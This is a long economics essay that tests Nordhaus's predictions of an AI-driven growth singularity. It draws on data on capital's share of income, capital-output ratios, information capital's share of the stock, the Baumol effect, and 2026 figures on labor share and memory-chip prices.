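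The Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence is less confident that the statistics will catch up. In Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don't*, he says AI may bring the biggest economic transformation in history and yet barely show up in the data, while widening wealth inequality. This could be true of people's well-being, since a free service can change their lives without adding to GDP. His claim is harder to reconcile with a singularity driven by machines replacing labor, because workers' share of income would fall even if statisticians misjudged the quality of everything the machines made.

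Earlier inventions also had large uncounted benefits. A course of antibiotics, for example, costs far less than the life it saves is worth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by Nordhaus that innovators captured about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Consumer revenue from generative AI was about $14 billion worldwide in 2025, or 11% of the sum of that revenue and the American surplus. The companies' profits, which are closer to what Nordhaus measured, would be a smaller share. On these rough figures, AI's uncounted benefits are large, but not unusually large for a major invention. Adding them to today's growth without adding the equivalent benefits to past growth would make growth appear to accelerate even if it had not.

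## Reading capital's share of income

Errors in measuring quality have little effect on capital's share of income, because the share is one sum of dollars divided by another. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus counted this test as positive because the share had been rising. By mid-2026 the share was higher than at any time since the American quarterly series began in 1947. The cause is hard to identify, because rents, tax law and weak competition can raise the share without any automation.

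### Why the share should approach 100%

In the past, accumulating capital has tended to reduce its returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to use them, while the hands gain value. Advanced robots would remove this limit because owners could add machines without running short of workers. In Nordhaus's model, this corresponds to an elasticity of substitution above one, and capital's share then rises toward 100% as machines improve.

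Capital's share of income is a stand-in for how strongly output responds to capital, but the two are sure to match only under competition. Suppose a firm produces $1,000 of output, and 1% more machines would raise that by $4, or 0.4%. A competitive firm keeps renting machines until the extra 1% costs exactly $4. All its machines then cost $400, so capital's share is 40%, matching the response of 0.4. If the firm had little competition, extra profit would push the share above 40% while the response stayed at 0.4.

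### Nordhaus's trend and the year 2100

Nordhaus fitted straight-line trends to capital's share from 1948 to 2015, for the whole American economy and for nonfarm business. The share had almost no trend over the full period, rising 0.03 percentage points a year in the whole economy and falling 0.04 in nonfarm business. He found an increase only when he let the trend change partway through, with the share rising about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and close to 0.5 since 2000.

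Nordhaus bases his forecast on the steepest of these trends, 0.47 percentage points a year for the whole economy since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches 80%. At 0.47 points a year, the share would take 85 years to rise from 40% to 80%, reaching that level in 2100. He adds a margin of 20 years either way, depending on the sample period.

That margin is too narrow to cover even his own regressions, because the trends since 1990 put the date in the 23rd century. The regressions seem to include both a trend for the whole period and an additional trend after the break. If so, the rise after the break is the sum of the two, which is smaller than the figures he reports. The table shows both readings, starting from a share of 40% in 2015.

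| Sector and period | Reported trend, points a year | Share reaches 80% | Sum of both trends | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy since 2000 | 0.47 | 2100 | 0.45 | 2104 |
| Nonfarm business since 2000 | 0.42 | 2110 | 0.32 | 2140 |
| Whole economy since 1990 | 0.19 | 2226 | 0.16 | 2265 |
| Nonfarm business since 1990 | 0.21 | 2205 | 0.06 | 2682 |

Nordhaus considers nonfarm business the better-measured of the two, and it gives the later date in three of the four comparisons.

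A straight-line projection could also put the date far too late. If the yearly rise of 0.47 points doubled in 2025 and every ten years after that, the share would reach 80% in about 2047, even though its path would match the straight line until 2025.

Even without such an acceleration, early growth in information capital's share of income can be misleading. In the earlier example, the share starts at 5%, effective capital per worker grows by 13% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. The share at first rises by only 0.12 percentage points a year because it is still small. At that rate, it would take about 600 years to reach 80%, but it takes 167 because the share rises five times as fast near the middle of its path as at the beginning. This first-year rise would also be undetectable in the national figures, which statisticians often revise by more than that.

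### The record of 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labor's share of output in nonfarm business, and the rest is capital's share in Nordhaus's broad sense. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips 2026) traces the series back to a peak in late 1960, and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby 2026) gives the figure for early 2000.

| Quarter | Labor's share, % | Everything else, % |
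|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2 | 33.8 |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9 | 36.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8 | 47.2 |

Capital's share has risen by about 0.42 percentage points a year since early 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 2104, so eleven more years of data have barely changed Nordhaus's forecast. The forecast still depends far more on the choice of dates than on the new data. The trend since 1960 implies 2187, while the latest quarter alone implies 2035.

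Today's 47.2% is not directly comparable with the 40% in Nordhaus's forecast. His two series stay at or below about 42% through 2015, while the Bureau's labor share, which according to Phillips has mostly been between 54 and 57% since 2010, implies 43 to 46% for capital. Part of the apparent jump therefore comes from a difference in definitions. Most of the fall in labor's share also came too early for generative AI to be the main cause. The share had already dropped from 63.9% to around 57% or lower by the early 2010s, so well over half of the decline since 2000 happened about a decade before generative AI came into wide use.

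The latest drop has more to do with prices than with machines. Labor's share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau's figures for the business sector, which includes farms, show labor costs per unit rising by 1.4% and prices by 4.7%. That lowered labor's share by about 3%, or nearly two percentage points. In the previous year, unit labor costs rose by 2.1% and prices by 2.0%, so the share hardly changed. Prices then rose much faster, and pay did not keep up. Productivity grew by 2.1% in both years, but its growth should have increased if firms had suddenly replaced many workers with machines.

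Much of the difference went to profits. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 17.8% over the year, the fastest increase since late 2021. Labor's share could recover if pay catches up, but there was no sign of this in the third quarter. Newsroom America reported that unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, so labor's share must have dropped again unless prices fell faster.

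All of these figures are provisional. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a labor share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, already a record low, before the Bureau revised it to 53.7%. That revision is as large as the average yearly change since 2000.

### What else can raise the share

#### Housing and depreciation

Statisticians treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves, and count most of this imaginary rent as capital income. Suppose capital receives $36 of an economy's $90 of business income and all of its $10 of housing income. Capital's share is 46%. If higher rents raise housing income to $15, the share rises to 48.6%, even though businesses divide their income as before. Nordhaus notes that some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement errors, so he treats his estimates as an upper bound on the change. But the Bureau's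 series leaves out owner-occupied housing, so imaginary rent cannot explain the record of 2026.

Nordhaus also counts depreciation, the value that assets lose as they age. Suppose output is $100, capital gets $40, and $10 of that replaces worn-out assets. Capital's net share is then $30 out of $90, or a third. If firms switch to computers that need replacing sooner, capital might get $44, of which $16 replaces worn-out assets. The gross share has risen by four points, but the net share is still a third.

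The net share is the better measure of how much owners can spend or save. The gross share is better for Nordhaus's test, because his model explains total output, including the part that replaces old machines. The model also predicts a shift toward short-lived information capital. So the rise in the gross share is real, but it doesn't show that the new computers have replaced workers.

#### Who counts as a worker

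Someone who runs a business earns a single income for both work and ownership. The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits this into labor and capital income by assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If a lawyer in her own practice makes $200 an hour and employees in the sector average $50, the other $150 counts as capital income. Growth in the earnings of successful professionals can therefore look like growth in income from machines.

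Tax law creates a similar problem inside companies. According to research quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 made it attractive to run a business as an S corporation, whose profits pass directly to the owners' tax returns. Owners who take their pay as profit avoid a 3.8% tax on wages, and the national accounts record that pay as capital income even though the owners do the same work as before. This lowers labor's measured share, and because owners have adopted the practice gradually, the effect looks like a long-run trend.

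#### Software and research

Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for its own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, the company's output is $100 and labor's share is 60%. If they count it as a $10 investment, output rises to $110 and labor's share falls to about 55%. Counting research and development as an investment has the same effect. Even when statisticians apply the new rule to past years, labor's share declines faster than under the old rule as companies spend more on software and research.

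In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas cited research in which labor's share has not fallen once the accounting rules are held constant. That finding would resolve most of the apparent puzzle about workers' pay. It is a weaker objection to Nordhaus's test, because software is information capital and its growing role is part of what he wants to detect. Leaving software out would make the series more consistent with old data but less useful for detecting a singularity.

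#### Market power

Suppose that under competition, workers receive $60 and capital $40 of every $100 of sales. If firms can then charge 10% more for the same goods, they sell them for $110, and capital's share rises to 45% even though firms have added no machines. By this reasoning, prices would have had to rise 21% relative to costs to explain the whole fall in labor's share since 2000. A 10% rise would explain about half.

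Angry Bear's *Sunday thought* (2026), an opinion piece, blames monopolization for much of the shift from wages to profits before AI, arguing that giant corporations can raise prices and hold down pay. Phillips emphasizes that workers' bargaining position has weakened markedly over the past five years.

High profits may also be a return on capital that statisticians do not count. *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* uses LinkedIn data on companies' information technology staff from 1990 to 2016 to estimate their digital capital, the mostly intangible investments needed to get value from computers. Firms have accumulated large amounts of it since the 1990s. To the extent that profits are a return on this capital, capital's share of income is closer to its true weight in production than the market-power explanation implies.

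Productivity data help a little to choose between these explanations. Large-scale automation should normally raise output per hour, while a firm that only raises its prices produces no more than before. The modest productivity growth of recent years therefore fits market power somewhat better than rapid automation. But Philip Trammell pointed out to Patel that machines might cost only slightly less than the workers they replace. Income would then move to capital while total output hardly grew. Trammell considers this unlikely to last, because technology able to automate so many jobs would probably make the economy grow very fast.

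#### Other countries

Explanations that apply only to the United States cannot be complete. Nordhaus cites Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that labor's share fell by about five percentage points worldwide from 1975 to 2012. The decline was similar in corporations and in whole economies. Corporate data exclude homeowners and most of the self-employed, so self-employment income and the rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves cannot account for all of it. The worldwide decline averaged less than 0.14 points a year, about a third of the American pace since 2000. At that rate, capital's share would take almost 300 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

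### Following a dollar down the supply chain

A factory can look almost fully automated while its suppliers employ many people. Suppose a computer sells for $1,000. The company that assembles it spends $800 on parts, pays $50 in wages and keeps $150 for capital, so capital's share of the remaining $200 is 75%. The parts maker pays $300 to workers, $300 to capital and $200 for materials, and the materials supplier pays $150 to workers and $50 to capital. Across the whole supply chain, workers and capital each receive $500, so capital's share is 50%.

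The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls this the network-adjusted private capital share and tracks it for electronics and for whichever sector has the highest value. As of July 2026, the share was flat or falling slightly in electronics, and the highest value in any sector was flat and below its peak from earlier in the century. The ordinary capital share, which the lab grades as strong evidence of a transformation, has moved very differently. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said the network-adjusted share for American computers and electronics was stable at about 50%.

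This matters because explosive growth requires machines that can make more machines. If capital's share is 50%, doubling all the capital in the supply chain without adding workers would raise computer production by about 41%, assuming an elasticity of one. If the share is 100%, the same increase in capital would double production, and the new machines could double it again. *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) makes self-replicating robots one of its conditions for labor's share to fall to zero. Another is that some households are patient enough to keep saving, because their savings finance the robots.

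Market power can distort this measure too, because a chip company's high profits count as capital income. The flat figure for electronics is therefore more informative, since profits from the AI boom should have pushed it up. But industry accounts often appear with a delay, so they may not yet include the most recent profits.

Even a supply chain with no workers would not guarantee a high capital share for the whole economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* lists Nordhaus among the many economists who expect labor's share to collapse under full automation, but argues that people want humans to provide some goods. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend most of their income on things like live ballet.

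Imas told Patel about an experiment on this kind of demand, in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they bid far less for the human-made print, but the number of copies did not affect bids for the AI print. Imas thinks human contact could also keep its value in ordinary jobs, such as when a doctor explains a diagnosis after machines have done the rest of the work.

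Trammell expects new machine-made products to keep attracting most spending. In Trammell's example, a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that automation would give everyone enough yurts, yogurt and horses, and that people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, machines brought a huge variety of new goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. If human services came to dominate spending, machines could reproduce themselves without people while labor's share of the whole economy stayed high. The network-adjusted share for electronics would show this self-reproduction even if the ordinary capital share did not.

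## Measuring how much capital there is and how much of it is information technology

Machines that could make more machines would change the capital stock as well as the division of income. In Nordhaus's model, capital grows faster than output, and information capital eventually makes up nearly all of the capital stock. He tested both predictions with the fixed assets accounts of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the American national accounts. BEA's director, Arora (2026), explains that these accounts cover structures, equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, research and development, and entertainment originals such as films.

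### The capital-output ratio since 1960

Nordhaus expected the real capital stock, counted in efficiency units, to rise faster and faster relative to output. To check, he divided private capital, after official adjustments for quality, by the output of American business. The 2017 revision gives these growth rates for the ratio:

| Type of capital | 1960–1990, % a year | 1990–2000, % a year | 2000–2012, % a year |
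|---|---|---|---|
| All private fixed assets | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Information processing equipment | 6.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Research and development | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Software | 18.2 | 10.2 | 3.2 |

Over the 52 years, the ratio for all capital fell by about a quarter, so he counted the test as negative. Information processing equipment, which includes medical instruments and photocopiers as well as computers, grew about 17-fold relative to output, but it was too small a part of the stock to reverse the decline. In the 1990s, information capital added only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of the overall ratio. The other nine-tenths of the stock shrank by about 1.7% a year relative to output.

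Even the ratios for information capital did not accelerate. Growth in the software ratio slowed the most, partly because software started from almost nothing in 1960.

The business cycle can easily distort this test. The overall ratio fell fastest in the 1990s, even though firms were investing heavily in computers, because output was also growing quickly. In a recession the ratio rises because output drops while buildings and machines remain. A 3% fall in output would undo 15 years of decline at the 2000–2012 pace. In 2025, a year without a recession, the ratio hardly moved because capital and output grew at almost the same rate.

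The ratio of capital to GDP also depends on prices. According to BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, private capital was worth $70.3 trillion at the end of 2024, or about 2.4 times GDP, compared with about 2.0 times in 1960. This ratio can rise while the real one falls if capital goods become more expensive relative to everything else. Between 2020 and 2022 the value of the stock rose by 28%, mostly because of higher prices, especially for houses and other structures.

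### Which way the ratio should move

The 2017 revision treats a rising ratio as a sign of a singularity, but the model's prediction depends on how economists count capital. The table uses the earlier example, in which machine quality improves by 10% a year and the labor force is constant.

| Capital's share of income | Output growth, % a year | Effective capital relative to output, % a year | Number of machines relative to output, % a year |
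|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.2 | +7.8 | −2.2 |
| 80% | 20 | +5 | −5 |
| Close to 100% | Rising without limit | Close to 0 | Close to −10 |

In efficiency units, capital grows faster than output throughout this example, as Nordhaus expected. But the ratio of capital to output rises more and more slowly, because output grows almost as fast as effective capital when capital's share approaches 100%. A test that required the ratio's rise to accelerate would therefore give a negative result even though the economy was already growing by 20% a year.

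If economists count machines without adjusting for quality, the ratio falls from the beginning, because each machine produces more and more. Official statistics lie between the two cases, since BEA adjusts for some quality improvements but probably not all. The measured ratio could therefore rise or fall during a singularity.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the test because changes in the ratio of capital to output are ambiguous. The lab expects that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each unit of capital would produce more, and the ratio would fall. A rising ratio could therefore mean that a singularity is beginning, or that firms have bought a lot of equipment that does not pay off.

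### What a dollar of new capital produces

In *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, Nachtrieb (2026) measures the inverse ratio, output per dollar of capital. From 1998 to 2023 it was flat or falling in 13 of 17 American sectors. Output per worker still grew by 1.9% a year because each worker had more capital to work with.

The average for a whole sector changes slowly, so Nachtrieb separates it from the output per dollar of newly bought capital. New capital affects the average only as it replaces or adds to the old:

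yearly change in the average = (output per dollar of new capital − average) × (fraction of the stock replaced each year + growth rate of the stock)

Suppose existing capital yields 50 cents of output per dollar each year, and new capital yields 45 cents. If capital lasts 13 years and the stock grows by 2% a year, the average yield falls by about half a cent in the first year. More productive new capital would raise the average just as gradually.

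In Nachtrieb's model, diminishing returns push the yield of new capital down toward the level at which firms barely break even. Better technology could push it up by making a dollar's worth of new equipment more capable, but Nachtrieb estimates that this effect has been zero since the Second World War. On this account, electrification, computers and the internet raised output per worker by leading firms to use more capital, without raising what a dollar of capital yields.

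AI might be the first technology to do so. If it raised the yield of new capital by 1% a year from 2027 in all 14 sectors that Nachtrieb models, output per worker would be growing by 2.4% a year by 2050, compared with 1.5% otherwise. Output per dollar of capital would curve upward in BEA's annual sector data. This means the capital-output ratio would fall, whereas in Nordhaus's test the sign of an approaching singularity is a rising ratio.

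The estimate of zero is very uncertain. Even in manufacturing and utilities, where the estimates are among the most precise, the confidence intervals extend to 5.2% a year, five times the improvement in the forecast. For eight of the 14 sectors, including information, 25 years of data hardly narrow the range. Nachtrieb also uses a 75-year record, which points to zero in manufacturing and finance, but a push of 1% a year in other sectors might still have gone undetected.

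Quality adjustment could also hide the upward curve. If statisticians count a chip with double the power as twice as much capital, output per unit of capital need not rise when chips improve. An upward curve would not by itself point to a singularity either, since 2.4% annual growth in output per worker is well within historical experience.

### Information capital's share of the stock

A clearer prediction is that information capital's share of the capital stock should approach 100% as an economy approaches a singularity. Nordhaus measured this share at current cost, as BEA recommends. BEA's *Detailed Data for Fixed Assets and Consumer Durable Goods* warns that indexes of real quantity are suitable for measuring growth but not for comparing shares. Between 1960 and 2012, the quantity of information processing equipment grew 17-fold relative to output, but its share of the capital stock's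 value only doubled, because its price fell so far.

These are the shares in the 2017 revision, with the last two rows calculated from the others and from the total for intellectual property:

| Share of private fixed assets, % | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Research and development | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Software | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
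| Other intellectual property, such as films | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All of these | 4.6 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Intellectual property as a whole rose from 2.8% to 6.4%, and Nordhaus counted the test as positive. But the combined share roughly doubled in the 30 years before 1990, then rose by only one point in the next 22 years, while the internet spread through the economy. The share of information processing equipment and software alone was 5.2% in 1990 and 5.3% in 2012. Research and development accounts for most of the increase after 1990, and much of that research, such as drug trials, has little to do with computing.

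#### Extrapolating to 80%

The combined share grew by about 1.5% a year from 1960 to 2012. Nordhaus projected it forward at that rate and concluded that it would not reach 80% within a century. The share would take 137 years to rise from 10.1% in 2012 to 80% in 2149.

A share cannot keep growing at a constant rate, because it would eventually pass 100%. On an S-shaped path, the ratio of information capital to all other capital grows at a constant rate instead, so the share grows more slowly as it nears 100%. The Stanford lab's tracker uses the same transformation for its share indicators. On the S-shaped path, the share would reach 80% after about 220 years, in 2232. If the slower trend of 1990–2012 continued, reaching 80% would take more than 400 years at a constant growth rate and nearly 700 on an S-shaped path.

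The 80% mark has little justification here, because in Nordhaus's simulation it refers to capital's share of *income*. All capital in the simulation is information capital from the start, so the simulation cannot show what happens when information capital reaches 80% of the capital stock. A real economy could reach that point while workers still earned most of the income, in which case capital's share of income would be far below 80%.

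### The share in the 2020s

In BEA's tables, intellectual property rose from 6.4% of private fixed assets in 2012 (as of the 2017 revision) to 7.7% in 2024. Its share grew about 1.5% a year, almost the same rate as between 1960 and 2012. The share dipped to 7.0% in 2022, when the value of buildings soared, and then recovered. A trend measured from 2022 would therefore show a rapid acceleration that is partly a rebound from high property prices.

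Nonresidential equipment, by contrast, fell from 15.5% of private fixed assets in 2012 to 13.2% in 2024, according to BEA. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that information processing equipment's share of nonresidential equipment has recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. That share was about 24% in 2012. If it is now between 24 and 30%, information processing equipment makes up 3.2 to 4.0% of all private fixed assets, which is still less than in 1990.

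Adding intellectual property gives a combined share of 11 to 12%. Nordhaus's trend, extended at a constant growth rate, would have reached 12.1% by 2024. With twelve more years of data, information capital's share is therefore on or slightly below his slow trend.

Including housing in total capital makes the share of information capital look small. Poleg's *What American Business Capital Is Made Of* leaves housing out and finds that intellectual property made up 15.1% of business capital in 2024. Adding information processing equipment would bring information capital to a little over a fifth of the total. The Stanford lab also excludes housing when it measures software and research as a share of private capital, and finds that this share is continuing its long upward trend. Two of its other indicators compare information capital only with similar assets, so a boom in property prices cannot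 distort them. One measures information processing equipment as a share of all nonresidential equipment, and the other measures software as a share of software and research combined. Software's share has recovered since the pandemic and is increasing.

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) extend into 2025 and include government capital. Equipment and intellectual property together rose from 18.7% of the capital stock at the end of 2022 to 19.7% in the third quarter of 2025, and structures made up the other 80%.

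### Why an investment boom barely moves the stock

The capital stock contains decades of past investment, so even a large change in what firms buy has little immediate effect on it. Spending on computers and related equipment rose by about half in 2025, to $271 billion, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. That total was only 0.4% of the value of the private capital stock.

Most investment also replaces capital that wears out or becomes obsolete. In the third quarter of 2025, private investment in fixed assets ran at $5.49 trillion a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Private Domestic Sectors; Gross Fixed Investment, Transactions*, and private depreciation ran at $4.26 trillion, according to BEA's *Consumption of fixed capital*. Investment was therefore adding only $1.23 trillion a year to the capital stock, or less than 2%.

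Depreciation is especially important for computer chips, which lose value quickly as better ones come out. Suppose firms spend $100 a year on servers that lose 30% of their value each year, and $100 a year on buildings that lose 2%. Each stock grows until its annual depreciation equals new spending, which happens at about $333 for servers and $5,000 for buildings. Servers then make up only 6% of the total stock despite receiving half of the investment. The gap is smaller in Poleg's figures, where intellectual property received 40.5% of new business investment in 2024 but made up 15.1% of the stock.

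If firms repeated every year the extra $92 billion they spent on computers in 2025, the stock would eventually grow by about $300 billion, with the same depreciation rates. That is less than 0.5% of today's private capital. For servers to make up 80% of the stock, firms would have to devote 98% of their investment to them. In an economy growing by 20% a year, they would have to devote about 90%, because recent purchases would make up more of the stock.

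Fast depreciation also makes information capital's share of capital income larger than its share of the capital stock. If owners need a 6% return on top of depreciation, $100 of servers must earn $36 a year, while $100 of buildings must earn only $8. If the stock were 10% servers and 90% buildings, servers would earn a third of capital income. They would earn 80% once they reached 47% of the stock. A test based on income would therefore give an earlier signal than one based on the stock's value, although it still would not measure how much income goes to workers.

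The same rapid depreciation limits how long a false alarm could last. If a boom in server purchases ended abruptly, the existing servers would lose half their value in about two years, and information capital's share would soon fall back. A share that stayed high for a decade would be much stronger evidence, because firms would have to keep replacing their equipment to sustain it.

Future changes in accounting could also make information capital's share jump. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national economic statistics, introduces AI as a distinct asset. AI is still difficult to value, because a model may be very expensive to train and then lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better one. If statisticians adopted the new category and found AI assets they had previously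 missed, information capital's share would rise even if firms had invested no more than before. Statisticians would need to revise earlier years in the same way to keep the series comparable.

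## Following the prices of information technology and the spending that responds

Information capital is a small share of the capital stock's value partly because its price keeps falling. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus used this price decline as a separate test, and he also examined whether consumers spend more or less on goods that get cheaper. He found no acceleration in either case. Recent prices are harder to interpret because AI services have become much cheaper while the memory chips in the computers that run them have become several times more expensive.

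### The price of capital relative to wages

How fast the average price of capital falls depends on how much of the capital is information capital. Suppose the price of information capital falls by 10% a year relative to wages, and the price of all other capital falls by 1%. The average price then falls by 1.9% a year if information capital makes up a tenth of the stock, 5.5% if it makes up half, and 9.1% if it makes up nine-tenths. Nordhaus therefore expected the price of all capital to fall ever faster as information capital spread through the economy. In his simulation, wages also accelerate, which would make the price of capital relative to wages fall faster still.

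He constructed a price index by dividing the value of the capital stock by BEA's index of its quantity. Relative to wages, the price of all private fixed assets fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12. Prices in the narrower categories he examined also fell no faster after 2000 than before. He concluded that the declines were "not accelerationist at all."

A price can fall relative to wages because capital gets cheaper or because pay rises. Nordhaus's wage test, in the same draft, makes it possible to separate the two:

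| Period | Capital price relative to wages, % a year | Real wages, % a year | Implied capital price relative to output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | −1.4 | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| 1990–2000 | −1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 2000–2012 | −0.5 | 1.1 | +0.6 |

The split is approximate, because the last wage figure runs to 2013 and the price test may use a different wage series. Still, Nordhaus's other wage series, for private business, also implies that capital became slightly more expensive relative to output in all three periods. He wrote that the prices of capital goods had fallen relative to output for most of the past half-century. That may be true of equipment, but it does not seem true of the whole capital stock. The previous section's figures also suggest that capital became more expensive, since the capital stock's value rose relative to GDP while its quantity fell.

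Slower pay growth therefore accounts for nearly all of the slowdown after 2000, and the capital-price test was almost a second wage test. A boom in pay would have produced a positive result even if machines had not improved.

Property prices can distort the test in the other direction. During the property boom of 2020–22, the price of capital almost certainly rose faster than pay. Limiting the test to equipment and software would avoid this problem, but the test could then no longer show information capital taking over the rest of the capital stock.

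### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that productivity barely grows in some activities. A string quartet, for example, needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying such services, slow-growing sectors take a rising share of spending and pull down average growth. Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that this effect, known as the Baumol effect or cost disease, lowered productivity growth in the United States between 1948 and 2001.

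If demand is elastic, the effect works in reverse and fast-growing sectors take over instead. Nordhaus calls this "cost euphoria" and illustrates it with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. If e is the elasticity of substitution in demand between the two goods, then

growth of (information spending ÷ handicraft spending) = (e − 1) × (productivity growth in information − productivity growth in handicrafts)

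Nordhaus applies this to computers, whose price was falling by about 10% a year relative to other consumer goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, computers' share of spending would grow by about 0.25 × 10 = 2.5% a year, so a share of 2.0% would become 2.6% after a decade. With an elasticity of 0.75, it would fall to 1.6%. The actual share rose almost exactly as much as an elasticity of 1.25 implies, although new uses for computers may explain part of the rise.

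The change has little effect on overall growth. Computers' contribution rises from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points a year over the decade. If the same conditions continued, computers would reach half of consumer spending after about 156 years. Even then, as the first section explained, demand alone could not make the economy grow faster than its fastest-growing sector.

### How spending responded to prices from 1929 to 2013

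To find out which way the effect works in practice, Nordhaus used BEA data on consumer spending in up to 90 categories, from housing to food that farmers grow for themselves. He regressed the change in spending on each category on the change in its relative price, with both in logarithms. A positive coefficient means that spending falls when the price falls, so demand is inelastic. Subtracting the coefficient from one gives the implied price elasticity. These are the results in the 2015 draft:

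| Period | Coefficient | Implied price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| All four periods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The pooled coefficient means that a 10% fall in a good's relative price reduces spending on it by about 2%. The coefficient is statistically significant (p = 0.037), and Nordhaus concluded that demand was inelastic. Of the four separate periods, only 1948–69 gives a significant result. The draft also prints a p-value of 0.012 for 1929–48, but the t-statistic beside it, 1.10, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.28.

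Pooling the periods hides a rise in the estimated elasticity, which has increased from one period to the next since the Second World War and is above one in the last. A rise would be expected if a "euphoria" were approaching, but the last estimate is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of one, and the number of categories also grew from 54 to 90. Newer data could help settle this, but the archive for the 2021 article would not, since Nordhaus last changed its data file for the Baumol analysis in June 2014.

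The regression also depends on strong assumptions, which Nordhaus states in the 2017 revision. Technology must cause the price changes, and anything else that shifts demand must be unrelated to technology. Rising incomes could violate the second condition. If people spend more of their income on health care as they get richer, and productivity in health care also grows slowly, the regression will attribute the extra spending to higher prices and make demand look less elastic than it is. He also notes that a single sector with rapidly falling prices could in principle come to account for all consumption, which an average across dozens of categories might not reveal until late.

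He therefore looked separately at technology goods. The draft gives these average changes, which appear to be yearly:

| Category | Relative price | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% |
| Internet | −5.4% | +24.7% |
| Telecommunications, first series | −2.9% | −1.3% |
| Telecommunications, second series | −6.3% | +3.3% |
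| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% |

The group's combined share rose in every period, unlike the shares of most goods that got cheaper. But three of the six categories lost share, and Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand. The internet's gain has little to do with its falling price, because hardly anyone had internet access at the start. Information equipment is a better example of elastic demand, with an implied elasticity of about 1.2.

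Finally, Nordhaus calculated how much these shifts had affected growth, using twelve well-measured categories that equal about a third of GDP. On average, the Baumol effect subtracted 0.098 percentage points a year from consumption growth, but only 0.015 points when gasoline is excluded. Gasoline prices depend heavily on the oil market, and drivers can't quickly cut back when they rise, so we can learn little about technology from most of the measured drag. The results are evidence against any boost to growth from changing demand, but only weak evidence for a cost disease.

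### Computers and memory chips in 2026

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026), the index for computers and related devices fell from 100 in December 2007 to 33.7 in December 2025, an average decline of about 6% a year. It then rose 4.6% by March 2026.

Computer prices resumed their rise after a dip in June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) shows them rising by 3.8% in August, 1.4% in September and 0.5% in October. Over the three months they rose by 5.8%, an annual rate of about 25%, while consumer prices as a whole rose by 1.4%. Software and accessories became about 3% cheaper over the same period. Smartphone prices rose by 1.4% in October, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) lists as their largest monthly increase on record. The Bureau could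 not publish a 12-month change for computers in October because a lapse in government funding had stopped it from collecting prices a year earlier.

A likely cause is more expensive DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by about 4%. Revenue per unit therefore rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, although a shift toward more expensive types of memory may explain part of this. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts revenue for the quarter at more than $192 billion.

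Price increases have since slowed. Before the third quarter, suppliers were signaling increases of around 30% (Li, 2026, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*). For the fourth quarter, the research firm TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15% (Evertiq, 2026, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*).

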